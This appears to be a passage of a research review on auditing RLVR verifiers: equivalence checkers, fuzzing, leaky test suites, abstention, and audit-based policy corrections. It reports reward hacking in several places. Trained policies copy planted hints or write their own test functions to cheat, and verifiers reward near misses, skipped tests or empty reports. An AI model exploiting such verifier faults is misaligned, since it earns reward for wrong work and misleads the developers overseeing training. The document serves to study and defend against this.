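Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two of the checkers are configurations of the Hugging Face library math-verify, one for LaTeX and one for plain expressions. The table shows the results for equivalent answers.

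| Checker | Pairs tested | Coverage | Accepted, of all pairs | Accepted, of those judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 28,570 | 100% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Three-stage cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| math-verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 100% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 100% | 53.8% | 53.8% |

Every answer in these tests was correct, so a perfect checker would score 100%. The rows are not fully comparable, because each covers only the forms that its checker is supposed to handle.

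The two math-verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs. Xin's rejection rates imply that nearly half of these disagreements involved answer forms, such as sets, that the plain-expression configuration is not meant to handle. Still, changing one setting can change the reward for a large share of correct answers.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures. For example, the checker accepted 1/2 in LaTeX but rejected the same expression followed by a period. The 93.0% figure depends partly on how many tests of each kind were run. The checker rejected 37.2% of 15,704 rewrites involving whitespace or punctuation and a similar share, 37.5%, of 634 rewrites of sets. Sets would account for much more of the error in a dataset with many set answers.

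The three-stage cascade tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra. The answers it failed to judge included every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction.

The cascade also accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. Its numerical comparison accepts anything within 0.01% of the reference, and one is exactly 0.01% of 10,000. Across all sizes, the cascade accepted 16.0% of off-by-one answers, while the other three checkers rejected all of them. Training with the cascade on counting problems with large answers could therefore reward many near misses.

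Xin did not train any models, so the audit does not measure how much these failures would affect a policy. A policy could probably learn to leave out a period, as the policies in Egashira and colleagues' experiments learned to avoid other systematic false negatives. These variations also occur at different rates in real responses than in the test set.

Another limit is that 2,000 of the 4,990 answers were synthetic, because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the answers in the existing datasets. Without the synthetic answers, the string normalizer's acceptance rate fell from 95.2% to 87.8%, slightly below the cascade's 88.3%. The method also cannot detect a wrong reference, because it treats every reference as correct.

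### Fuzzing for false positives

Fuzzing, a standard method in software testing, feeds a program many unusual inputs to find the ones it mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses fuzzing to look for wrong responses that earn a reward. Ray used templates to generate responses with known faults, such as two contradictory final answers, then ran each response through a deliberately faulty verifier and a stricter one. If only the faulty verifier accepts a response, that verifier probably lacks a check.

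Ray then added the missing checks one at a time. The table shows the share of wrong responses that the verifier still accepted after each addition. A tool call is a structured command that names a tool and gives its arguments.

| Task | Starting verifier | After each added check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Takes the first number in the response: 83.3% | Require a marked final answer: 23.3%; reject contradictions: 23.3%; tighten the numerical tolerance: 0% |
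| Tool calls | Checks only that required fields exist: 87.4% | Check the tool's name: 74.8%; argument values: 37.4%; extra fields: 24.8%; duplicate fields: 12.4%; exact format: 0% |
| Programs | Accepts the expected text if the program prints it: 55.0% | Require a returned value: 26.0%; add hidden tests: 0%; check the function's name: 0%; add a time limit: 0% |

The order in which checks are added affects how useful each one appears. The check that rejects contradictions removed no errors in mathematics, but it might have removed some if Ray had added it first.

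Ray also let a simple learning algorithm choose among response templates. With the faulty mathematics verifier, its average reward reached 0.97, although only 17% of its answers were correct. With the strict verifier, the reward and the share of correct answers were both 0.91. This shows that reward can be high when most answers are wrong, but a language model would have to find the wrong answers that earn reward itself instead of choosing them from a list.

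In a test of existing software, math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All 10 mentioned the reference value in passing without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the designer requires. A checker built on the SymPy algebra library accepted all 40 correct responses and none of the 60 wrong ones.

A third program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it could not parse any of them, so its coverage was also zero. Its false-positive count therefore doesn't measure how often it would accept wrong tool calls that it could parse.

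### Near misses that do too much

Many near misses leave something out or contain a wrong value. An agent can also do everything the user asked and then change something else. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) edited correct runs to produce both kinds of mistake. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena consists of tasks in office software.

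AppWorld's verifiers rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work, but they passed 39 of 48 runs in which Abrich repeated the last action of a correct run. Abrich did not count 33 of these as errors because the repetition had added no records. A separate check of the stored data confirmed that the other six were false positives. In three of them, the agent had sent a coworker the same payment request twice. Adding a check on the number of new records caught all six without rejecting the correct runs.

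In WorkArena, Abrich filled in a form field that the task did not mention. The verifier, called once after submission, passed all 36 runs that Abrich could evaluate. Another 48 planned comparisons failed for technical reasons, and Abrich left them unresolved instead of counting them as passes or rejections. Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so these results show that the faults exist but not how often agents would encounter them.

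### Zero errors in testing is not zero in use

Ray's final verifiers made no errors on the generated responses, but Ray had designed both the checks and the faults they were meant to catch. Even if a verifier rejected all of 120 randomly chosen wrong responses, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. That limit does not apply here because the generated responses were not a random sample of what a policy writes.

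Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, compared a verifier's errors on the test cases used to adjust it with its errors on new ones. The verifier compares the output of an agent's program with that of existing scientific software. They adjusted it until it made no errors on 35,873 test cases, then tested it without further changes on 1,200 new ones. It accepted three of 800 invalid outputs and rejected six of 400 valid ones.

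The overall error rate was 0.75%, but all six wrongful rejections involved three-dimensional shapes. The verifier rejected a quarter of the valid shapes in the audit because they described the same surface with a different mesh. In a separate review, people who did not know the verifier's decisions found that it had accepted two of 100 invalid outputs and rejected two of 100 valid ones.

Auditing a verifier on real responses avoids having to guess which mistakes the policy will make. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* describes a 2026 audit of verifiers that an AI model wrote to check counterexamples to mathematical statements. The team abandoned a set of hand-written tests and examined the verifiers' decisions on the policy's own output. They confirmed 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections. With a sample this small, the true share of wrong acceptances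 could be as high as 7%. The policy's responses will also change as it learns, so later audits are still needed.

### A test suite that rewards wrong programs

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, audited a widely used set of software tests and then trained models on it. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task. MBPP+ adds about 105 more. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each task and ran both sets of tests:

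leakiness = programs that pass MBPP but fail MBPP+ / programs that pass MBPP

If 10 of the 16 programs pass the original tests and 4 of those 10 fail the extra tests, the task's leakiness is 40%. Over all tasks, leakiness was 15.3%.

Zhang then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 tasks. The original tests determined the reward in five runs, and only the extra tests did in another five. Each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang fixed the main comparisons in advance, and also how large a drop in performance would count as important.

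The audit predicted well where the two sets of tests would disagree during training. On the 77 tasks flagged as leaky, 45.9% of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the extra ones, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks. The rank correlation between a task's leakiness and the share of its rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 0.80, and 0.79 after Zhang adjusted for difficulty. However, both measurements rely on the same extra tests, so a faulty extra test would raise both.

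Training on the original tests increased the training reward by 8.37 points but made little difference on new tasks, where models trained on the extra tests solved 0.20 percentage points more. The upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set.

The leak may have done little harm because the policy was already making these mistakes. Zhang examined 11 common errors that the original tests accepted. For nine of them, untrained models produced the error at least as often among the programs that passed. The errors' share of the rewards did not grow during training. Longer runs of 800 steps on two other models also showed no growth, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a small increase.

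These errors also differed from task to task, which may explain why they did not spread like the patterns in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. A policy that learns to include a certain word can be rewarded for it on every problem, while a mistake about one function probably isn't rewarded on other tasks. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, so the result may not hold for larger models or longer tasks.

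Sixteen programs per task can be too few for an audit to detect leaks. On one task, only one of the 16 passed the original tests, and it also passed the extra ones, so the audit found no leaks. During training, more than half of the rewarded programs on that task failed the extra tests. Programs written during training revealed leaks in 74 tasks where the audit had found none.

The audit can still show a developer where to start, because repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the disputed rewards. But before changing the original tests, the developer needs to know which set of tests is wrong.

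### When the auditor's reference is wrong

A program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones appears to be a false positive. Zhang checked whether this was true for each of the 2,821 such programs in the main experiment. In a first sample of 24, eight verdicts depended on faults or ambiguities in the tests. In a second sample, evidence overturned six of 20 verdicts that a program was wrong.

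Zhang therefore wrote rules for excluding cases in which the program was not at fault, and revised them as more problems appeared. Under the first set of rules, 68.84% of the programs counted as wrong. Later versions lowered the figure to 59.91% and then to 47.57%. Treating nearly every failure as a wrong program would have given 95%. The table shows some of the faults in the extra tests.

| Task | Fault |
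|---|---|
| Find the longest run of capital letters | The stored solution has a bug, so 48 of 102 tests expect wrong answers. For "Aaa", they expect 0 instead of 1 |
| Compute a sum from a whole number | Three tests supply decimal numbers, which the task does not allow |
| Remove names that start with a lowercase letter | The stored solution applies an extra condition, so 38 of 111 tests fail programs that follow the instructions |
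| Decide whether an expression is balanced | One test uses an empty expression, which the instructions do not cover |

The final figure has a wide 95% interval, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the programs come from the same few tasks. The shares for two other models were 45.4% and 62.8%, but Zhang reviewed the programs behind the higher figure least thoroughly. Each new rule could only exclude programs, so more review could lower these figures further. The review covered only programs that failed the extra tests, so it could not find wrong programs that passed both sets of tests.

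The labels used in an audit can also be wrong. In Li, Shi and colleagues' review, people disagreed with four of the 200 labels the team had assigned when constructing the cases. An auditor who treats such labels as certain may change a correct verifier to match a wrong label. When a verifier and its audit disagree, someone should check both against the task, and leave the case unresolved if the instructions do not show which is right.

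### Removing or corrupting the reference

The tests so far all have a right verdict. Testing abstention requires cases in which the verifier lacks the information to give one.

The simplest such test is to delete the reference. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with 12 judge models in *VerifyBench*, a different benchmark from the one of the same name discussed earlier, with 2,000 responses, half of them correct. Without references, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and 11 of the 12 judges lost between 5.6 and 19 percentage points. A judge can sometimes solve the problem itself, so whether it should abstain when the reference is missing depends on its confidence, as in Chow's rule.

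The same benchmark shows how an accuracy score can hide missing verdicts. The math-verify library scored 8.6% on text answers, while a checker that rejected every response would score 50%. Math-verify probably scored so low because the benchmark counted its failures to parse a response as errors.

For software, the equivalent of a missing reference is a test that did not run. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked the official verifiers for 267 agent tasks and removed 45 of the tasks because of faults. In 35 of those, the software counted skipped tests as passes. In another, the verifier opened a web page to check for a warning, and counted a browser that failed to start as "no warning". Some verifiers also gave full credit when the test report was empty, so a program that did nothing could pass. In all of these cases, the verifier should have given no verdict.

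A developer can also replace the reference with a wrong answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges this way on four sets of questions, and counted a verdict as right if it followed the false reference. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's score fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

A judge with GPT-5's high score would be dangerous in training, because it would usually reward the planted error. GPT-4o's score is about what a judge would get by rejecting every response, and Lee and colleagues found that judges often rejected responses that matched the false reference. Rejecting a whole group of responses does less harm than rewarding the error, but it still records a fault in the data as the policy's failure. The judges could answer only "correct" or "incorrect", so a developer who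 repeats the test should add "no verdict" and count it as the right result when the reference is false.

Abrich tried a similar mismatch by grading a correct run of one task with the verifier for another. None of the 2,263 mismatched runs in AppWorld or the 426 in WorkArena passed. Using the wrong task's verifier would therefore probably not reward the wrong behavior, but it could record correct runs as failures with no sign that the verifier was at fault.

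### A sequence of tests

A developer can apply these methods in the following order. The examples assume that the reference is 1/3.

| Test | Example | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The reference against itself | The response is 1/3 | Accept |
| 2. Equivalent answers | The response is 2/6, or 1/3 followed by a period | Accept |
| 3. Near misses | The response is 1/4 or −1/3 | Reject |
| 4. A missing reference | The reference field is empty | No verdict |
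| 5. A corrupted reference | The reference is "1/", or a wrong value such as 1/5 | No verdict |

The first test is simple, but AI models that write verifiers often submit ones that would fail it. When Yin and colleagues had 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks, the verifiers accepted an average of 21% to 70% of valid solutions, depending on the model. In the records that the team analyzed in detail, 88% to 96% of wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected every test case for their task. Of the 16 faulty verifiers that the team read closely, eight had never accepted a correct solution before the model submitted them.

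For the second and third tests, the developer should report coverage and errors separately for each answer form and include real responses from the policy. For the fourth and fifth tests, it helps to try correct, incorrect and empty responses. An exact-match checker might accept an empty response when the reference is also empty because the two strings are identical.

The developer can check the audit itself by running it on deliberately useless verifiers. Yin and colleagues require their test cases to expose a verifier that always accepts, one that always rejects, and one that accepts only the reference solution. An audit of abstention should add a verifier that always abstains. That verifier would pass the fourth and fifth tests but fail the first three.

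The two corrupted references in the table test different abilities. Any checker should abstain on "1/", but abstaining on 1/5 requires evidence that a parser cannot supply, such as a second reference or a judge that solves the problem independently. A verifier without such evidence will fail the 1/5 case, so the developer will have to look for wrong references in the dataset.

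## How can abstentions and verdicts be audited during training?

Moya and colleagues proved that a training run's log of prompts, responses, verdicts and updates is generally not enough to identify the responses that the verifier wrongly accepted.

### What a training log cannot reveal

The proof compares two accounts of which responses are correct. In one, every response that the verifier accepts is correct. In the other, some accepted responses are wrong. For example, the verifier accepts the answer 14, which is right in one account and wrong in the other. Now imagine the same training run under each account, with the same random choices:

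1. Both runs start from the same policy with empty logs.
2. The software draws the same prompt in each run, and the policy writes the same response.
3. The verifier is a fixed program whose verdict depends only on the prompt and response, so it returns the same verdict.
4. The software makes the same update, so the policies and the logs still match.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until training ends.

A monitor that uses only the log must therefore give the same output for both runs. It will either raise a false alarm in the run where every accepted response is correct or miss the errors in the other run.

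Knowing that a verifier makes errors doesn't reveal which verdicts are wrong. Suppose it accepts both 14 and 12 as answers to the same question, and only one is right. The log is the same in either case, so no method that relies only on the log is guaranteed to make the wrong answer less likely without risking the same for the right one. A KL penalty doesn't remove this limit. If it keeps the KL divergence from the starting model at 0.02, the probability of a wrongly accepted response can change by at most √(0.02/2), or 10 percentage points, but the penalty doesn't control whether that probability rises or falls.

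The proof assumes that the verifier stays fixed and accepts every correct response. Allowing it to reject some correct responses doesn't help, because even more accounts of which responses are correct then fit the same log. Outside knowledge can help. For example, a developer who knows the question asks for a prime number can rule out both 14 and 12.

Moya and colleagues' result probably also applies to missing references, which they did not study. If a verifier guesses when it has no reference, the log records its guesses as ordinary 1s and 0s, and later analysis of the verdicts cannot reliably separate the right guesses from the wrong ones. Recording "no verdict" instead gives the developer a list of cases to check, though it doesn't reveal which responses were correct.

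### Using audits to correct the policy

Moya and colleagues get the missing information by auditing accepted responses, and use the results to adjust the policy during training. Let g be the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises the probability of acceptance fastest, and h the direction that raises the probability of a wrongly accepted response fastest. Their projected audit correction removes the part of h that lies along g, then moves the policy against the rest:

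correction = −λ × (h − (g·h / g·g) × g)

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. In a policy with two parameters, g might be (1, 0) and h (0.6, 0.8). Removing the part of h along g leaves (0, 0.8). A small step against (0, 0.8) makes wrongly accepted responses less likely without changing the probability of acceptance. If the verifier accepts every correct response, correct responses must then become more likely by the same amount. A step directly against h would also reduce wrong acceptances, but it would lower the probability of acceptance.

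The developer doesn't need to audit every accepted response. If each has a one-in-four chance of an audit, the software counts each error it finds four times, so the estimate of h is right on average.

The experiment tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, using an invented task. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right but whose first ten contained a mistake, so copying the hint earned a reward. The table shows average results on test prompts after 20 rounds of training, with five runs for each method.

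| Training | Audits per run | Responses accepted | Responses correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 0 | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 0 | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO, every accepted response audited | 293 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, a quarter of accepted responses audited | 72 | 99.5% | 95.2% |

The acceptance rates after training are almost identical, so a developer looking only at rewards could not tell the worst policy from the best.

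Moving directly against h eventually worked just as well, with 98.4% correct under full audits and 96.1% with a quarter audited. The projection mainly made learning faster. After five rounds with full audits, accuracy was 85.0% using the projection and 65.6% without it. These results come from one small model, with perfectly accurate audits and an obvious shortcut in every prompt, so they show that the method can work but not how well it would work on realistic tasks.

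### Which accepted responses to audit

A developer who can't audit every response can audit those where a mistake would do the most harm. A wrongly accepted response gets a larger advantage when few others in its group pass, so an audit there prevents more harm.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, compared ways of choosing which accepted responses to audit on programming problems where the policy could cheat by writing its own test function. They trained Qwen3-4B from a checkpoint that cheated in 24% of its responses, and set the audit budget at a third of the accepted responses. Auditing the groups with the fewest accepted responses first reduced cheating to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same penalty, choosing groups at random left cheating at 36% to 52% late in training, and choosing single responses at random left it at 46% to 56%.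 The targeted method also used about half as many audits, because the budget shrank as cheating disappeared.

The size of the penalty for wrong responses caught by an audit also mattered. With rewards of 1 and 0, changing the reward of the only accepted response in a group from 1 to 0 makes every advantage zero, so the policy doesn't unlearn the mistake. Li and colleagues use a penalty that would be −1 on this scale. In a group of eight, the wrong response then has an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven have +0.38, which exactly reverses the original update. When they gave caught responses the same reward as ordinary failures, auditing the groups with the fewest acceptances was no better than auditing random groups.

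Random audits worked for Moya and colleagues partly because they used each error they found to account for errors they had not looked for. Li and colleagues tried two corrections of this kind on arithmetic puzzles. Both reduced cheating, but final accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with the targeted method because the corrections made the updates noisier.

However, targeted audits are a poor way to measure the verifier's error rate. They oversample groups with few accepted responses, which tend to come from hard prompts, and the error rate in those groups may be very different from the rate elsewhere. A developer who wants both to correct the policy and to know the overall error rate needs a separate random sample.

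### When outcome checks are unavoidable

Outcome checks can be expensive, so a developer may prefer an imperfect reward that doesn't require them. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) shows when such a reward cannot be enough. Suppose two situations look the same to the learner and produce the same imperfect reward, but every action that succeeds in one fails in the other. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time in one then succeeds at most 10% of the time in the other. If the best policy for each situation succeeds 90% of the time, any learner that never checks an outcome has at least an even chance, in one of the situations, of scoring 40 or more percentage points below the best policy. Outcome checks are unnecessary if the information available without them already identifies the right outcome.

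Wang also considers intermediate checks, which reveal hidden facts about a task without revealing whether the agent succeeded. In the experiments, an attempt cost 0.01, an intermediate check 0.1 and an outcome check 1. Learning what to remember often cost much less with intermediate checks. When success depended on four hidden events, learning only from outcomes cost up to 87 times as much. But agents with intermediate checks and a misleading free reward, but no outcome checks, did no better than chance in any of seven tasks.

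A small share of outcome checks can be enough if the software weights them correctly. Wang pays

reward = free reward + (true outcome − free reward) / ρ

when it checks a response, which happens with probability ρ, and the free reward otherwise. Suppose the free reward gives 0.8 to a wrong answer and ρ is 5%. The wrong answer earns 0.8 in 95% of cases and 0.8 − 0.8/0.05 = −15.2 in the other 5%, for an average of zero, which is the reward it deserves.

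Wang tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic. Each prompt included a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time, and half of the free reward depended on copying it.

| Reward | Outcome checks during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free reward only | 0 | 31.8% |
| True outcome for 5% of responses, free reward for the rest | 1,242 | 32.0% |
| Weighted formula, 5% checked | 1,263 | 96.5% |
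| True outcome for every response | 25,600 | 98.2% |

Simply replacing 5% of the rewards with true outcomes failed because the other 95% still rewarded copying. The weighted formula needed few checks during training, but building the free reward had already taken 4,096 labels. A version that used only the checked outcomes reached 97.5% with 1,288 checks, though it learned more slowly. Each result is an average of three runs.

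A developer could probably use the same formula for undecided responses, with a guess in place of the free reward. Wang did not test this, and ordinary GRPO would distort the result because it divides by the standard deviation. If one response in a group gets −15.2 and the others get between 0 and 1, that division limits the first response's advantage to about −2.65 and gives each of the others roughly +0.38, so wrong responses that nobody checked would be reinforced along with correct ones. Wang's experiment avoided this by comparing each reward with the average of the others and not dividing by the standard deviation.

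### Sampling the abstentions

An audit of abstentions measures how many correct responses go without a verdict, but a developer first needs to know where the abstentions come from. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) describes a fact-checking system in which a judge model can answer "not enough information", and validation rules can also cancel a verdict that cannot be traced to a passage. Across ten judges, the rules removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one. In the overall results, the judge appeared to abstain too often, and the researchers found the cause only when they recorded the verdict before and after validation. An RLVR log should likewise record the original output, the final verdict and the reason for any abstention.

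The audit itself has four steps:

1. Sort the abstentions from a recent period of training into strata, such as subject, difficulty and answer form.
2. Draw responses at random within each stratum.
3. Have a stronger source judge them. This could be an expert, a proof, or a slower verifier with a record of accuracy on that kind of answer. It should also be able to leave a case unresolved.
4. Calculate the share of correct responses in each stratum, then weight each result by the stratum's share of all abstentions.

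In this invented example, a developer audits 400 abstentions and finds that 120 of the responses were correct.

| Why the verifier abstained | Share of abstentions | Audited | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not parse the units | 50% | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Could not compare an interval or set | 30% | 120 | 72 | 60% |
| Found no final answer | 20% | 80 | 18 | 22.5% |
| All | 100% | 400 | 120 | 30% |

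The usual 95% margin of error for a simple random sample is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400) = 0.045

so the estimate is 30%, give or take 4.5 points. Sampling within strata narrows the margin slightly, to about 4 points. If the verifier abstains on 20% of all responses, then 0.2 × 0.3, or about 6% of all responses, were correct but earned no reward. If half of the policy's responses are correct, the verifier is abstaining on 12% of the correct ones.

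The strata also show that better handling of intervals and sets would recover 72 of the 120 correct responses, even though these cases make up less than a third of the abstentions.

The weights matter when a developer audits some strata more heavily than others. If half of the 400 audits had gone to intervals and sets and the rest had been split equally, about 39% of the audited responses would have been correct. Weighting the strata by their true shares brings the estimate back to 30%.

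Sampling responses from many different prompts is also better than auditing whole groups. If correctness among undecided responses is as correlated within a group as the verifier errors that Xin measured (0.53), the 400 responses in 50 groups of eight give only about as much information as 85 independent responses, and the margin of error grows from 4.5 to almost 10 points.

Auditors should count unresolved cases separately. If an auditor confirms that 120 of 400 sampled responses are correct but cannot resolve another 40, the share of correct responses in the sample is between 30% and 40%. Excluding the 40 gives 33%, which assumes that they are correct as often as the rest.

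### Sampling the verdicts

The same method works for accepted and rejected responses, as in the audit from *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* described earlier. If the verifier can abstain, a developer would also sample the undecided responses.

If an audit finds no errors, the usual formula gives a misleading margin of error of zero. Suppose 300 randomly chosen accepted responses are all correct. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, if n random checks find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/n. With 100 error-free checks in each of three strata, the bound for each stratum would be only about 3%.

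A Wilson interval, which Xin uses for each answer form, is more reliable than the usual formula when there are few checks or the error rate is near zero. For 20 checks with no errors, the interval runs from zero to 16%.

These limits assume that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor misses a fifth of them, the limit after 300 clean checks rises from 1% to about 1.25%. A random sample can also miss a rare mistake that the policy is about to exploit. If one accepted response in a thousand contains such a mistake, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of including one, so targeted searches for errors are useful even after a random audit finds none.

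### Repeating the audit as the policy changes

Audits need repeating because the policy's responses change during training and its mistakes may become harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi note that this growing difficulty is still a hypothesis for verifiers with reference answers, which repeated audits could test.

The abstention rate can stay the same while the verifier abstains on more correct responses. Suppose the verifier keeps abstaining on 20% of responses, but the share of those that are correct rises from 30% to 60%. Correct responses left unrewarded because of abstention then double from 6% to 12% of all responses. A developer should therefore repeat the audit at fixed intervals, and also whenever the verifier or the mix of prompts changes or abstentions rise sharply in any stratum.

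Repeated audits raise the chance that at least one gives a wrong result. If a developer calculates 20 independent 95% intervals, there is a 64% chance that at least one misses the true value. Hu and colleagues address this by dividing the allowed chance of failure among successive certificates. With a total allowance of 5% over 20 audits, each gets 0.25%. Bounding the error rate at 1% then takes about 600 error-free checks per audit, instead of the 300 that a single audit would need with the full 5%.

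Another approach lets the developer look at the results after every check. Khosravi and Huo developed it for the deployed models described earlier, and a developer could adapt it with audit labels. The software keeps a score that starts at 1. If the error limit is 5%, one possible setting multiplies the score by 1.025 after each correct response and by 0.525 after each error. If the true error rate stays at or above 5%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the developer looks. Reaching 20 takes 122 checks without an error, compared with 59 for a single test planned in advance. Each error sets the score back by about 26 correct responses.

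A score built up under an earlier policy can be out of date. Khosravi and Huo point out that a test calibrated before an update may not remain valid afterward, because the update can change both the responses and the confidence scores used to select them. The developer should start a new score after a large change in the policy.

Moya and colleagues warn that a correction based on audits can reduce errors for one policy but weaken or even reverse as training continues, so the software needs labels for recent responses.

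### What to report

Studies of RLVR rarely describe the verifier in enough detail for others to reproduce its errors, so Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol. The table lists the protocol's main items, with additions for verifiers that can abstain.

| Topic | Items in the protocol | Additions for abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Version, settings for extracting answers, coverage, output limit | The rule for abstaining and the reward paid when it applies |
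| Errors | False-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own responses, at the start and end of training; share of invalid outputs | Abstention rate by subject, difficulty, answer form and cause; share of audited abstentions that were correct |
| Training | A trusted measure of reward beside the training reward; final and best checkpoints; variation between runs | Results of each audit, with its date in training, sample size and unresolved cases |
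| Evaluation | More than one model family; benchmarks newer than the model; results by category | Accuracy in the categories where the verifier abstains most |
| Data | Audited reference answers; released verdicts and code | Abstentions kept separate from rejections |

The protocol also calls for testing model-based verifiers with adversarial responses. For rewards based on votes, it calls for measuring the accuracy of both the rewards and the pseudo-labels.

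Every error rate should be reported with coverage, the share of entries the verifier judged, and it helps to give the rate both for all entries and for only those judged. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect false citations, includes a checker that abstains on 12% to 14% of entries. The checker's false-positive rate was 5.1% over all entries and 5.6% over those it judged, so its low rate did not come from abstaining on difficult cases.

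Two further rates measure whether the verifier abstains on the right cases. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, defines over-commitment as the share of cases that call for abstention but receive a definite verdict. Over-abstention is the share of cases with a definite answer on which the system abstains. A developer could measure both during training by regularly running the verifier on cases with usable and deliberately corrupted references, without using the results to update the policy. If the verifier gives a verdict on 20 of 50 corrupted cases and abstains on 95 of 950 usable ones, its over-commitment rate is 40% and its over-abstention rate is 10%. The developer could not infer either rate from the overall abstention rate, which is 12.5%.
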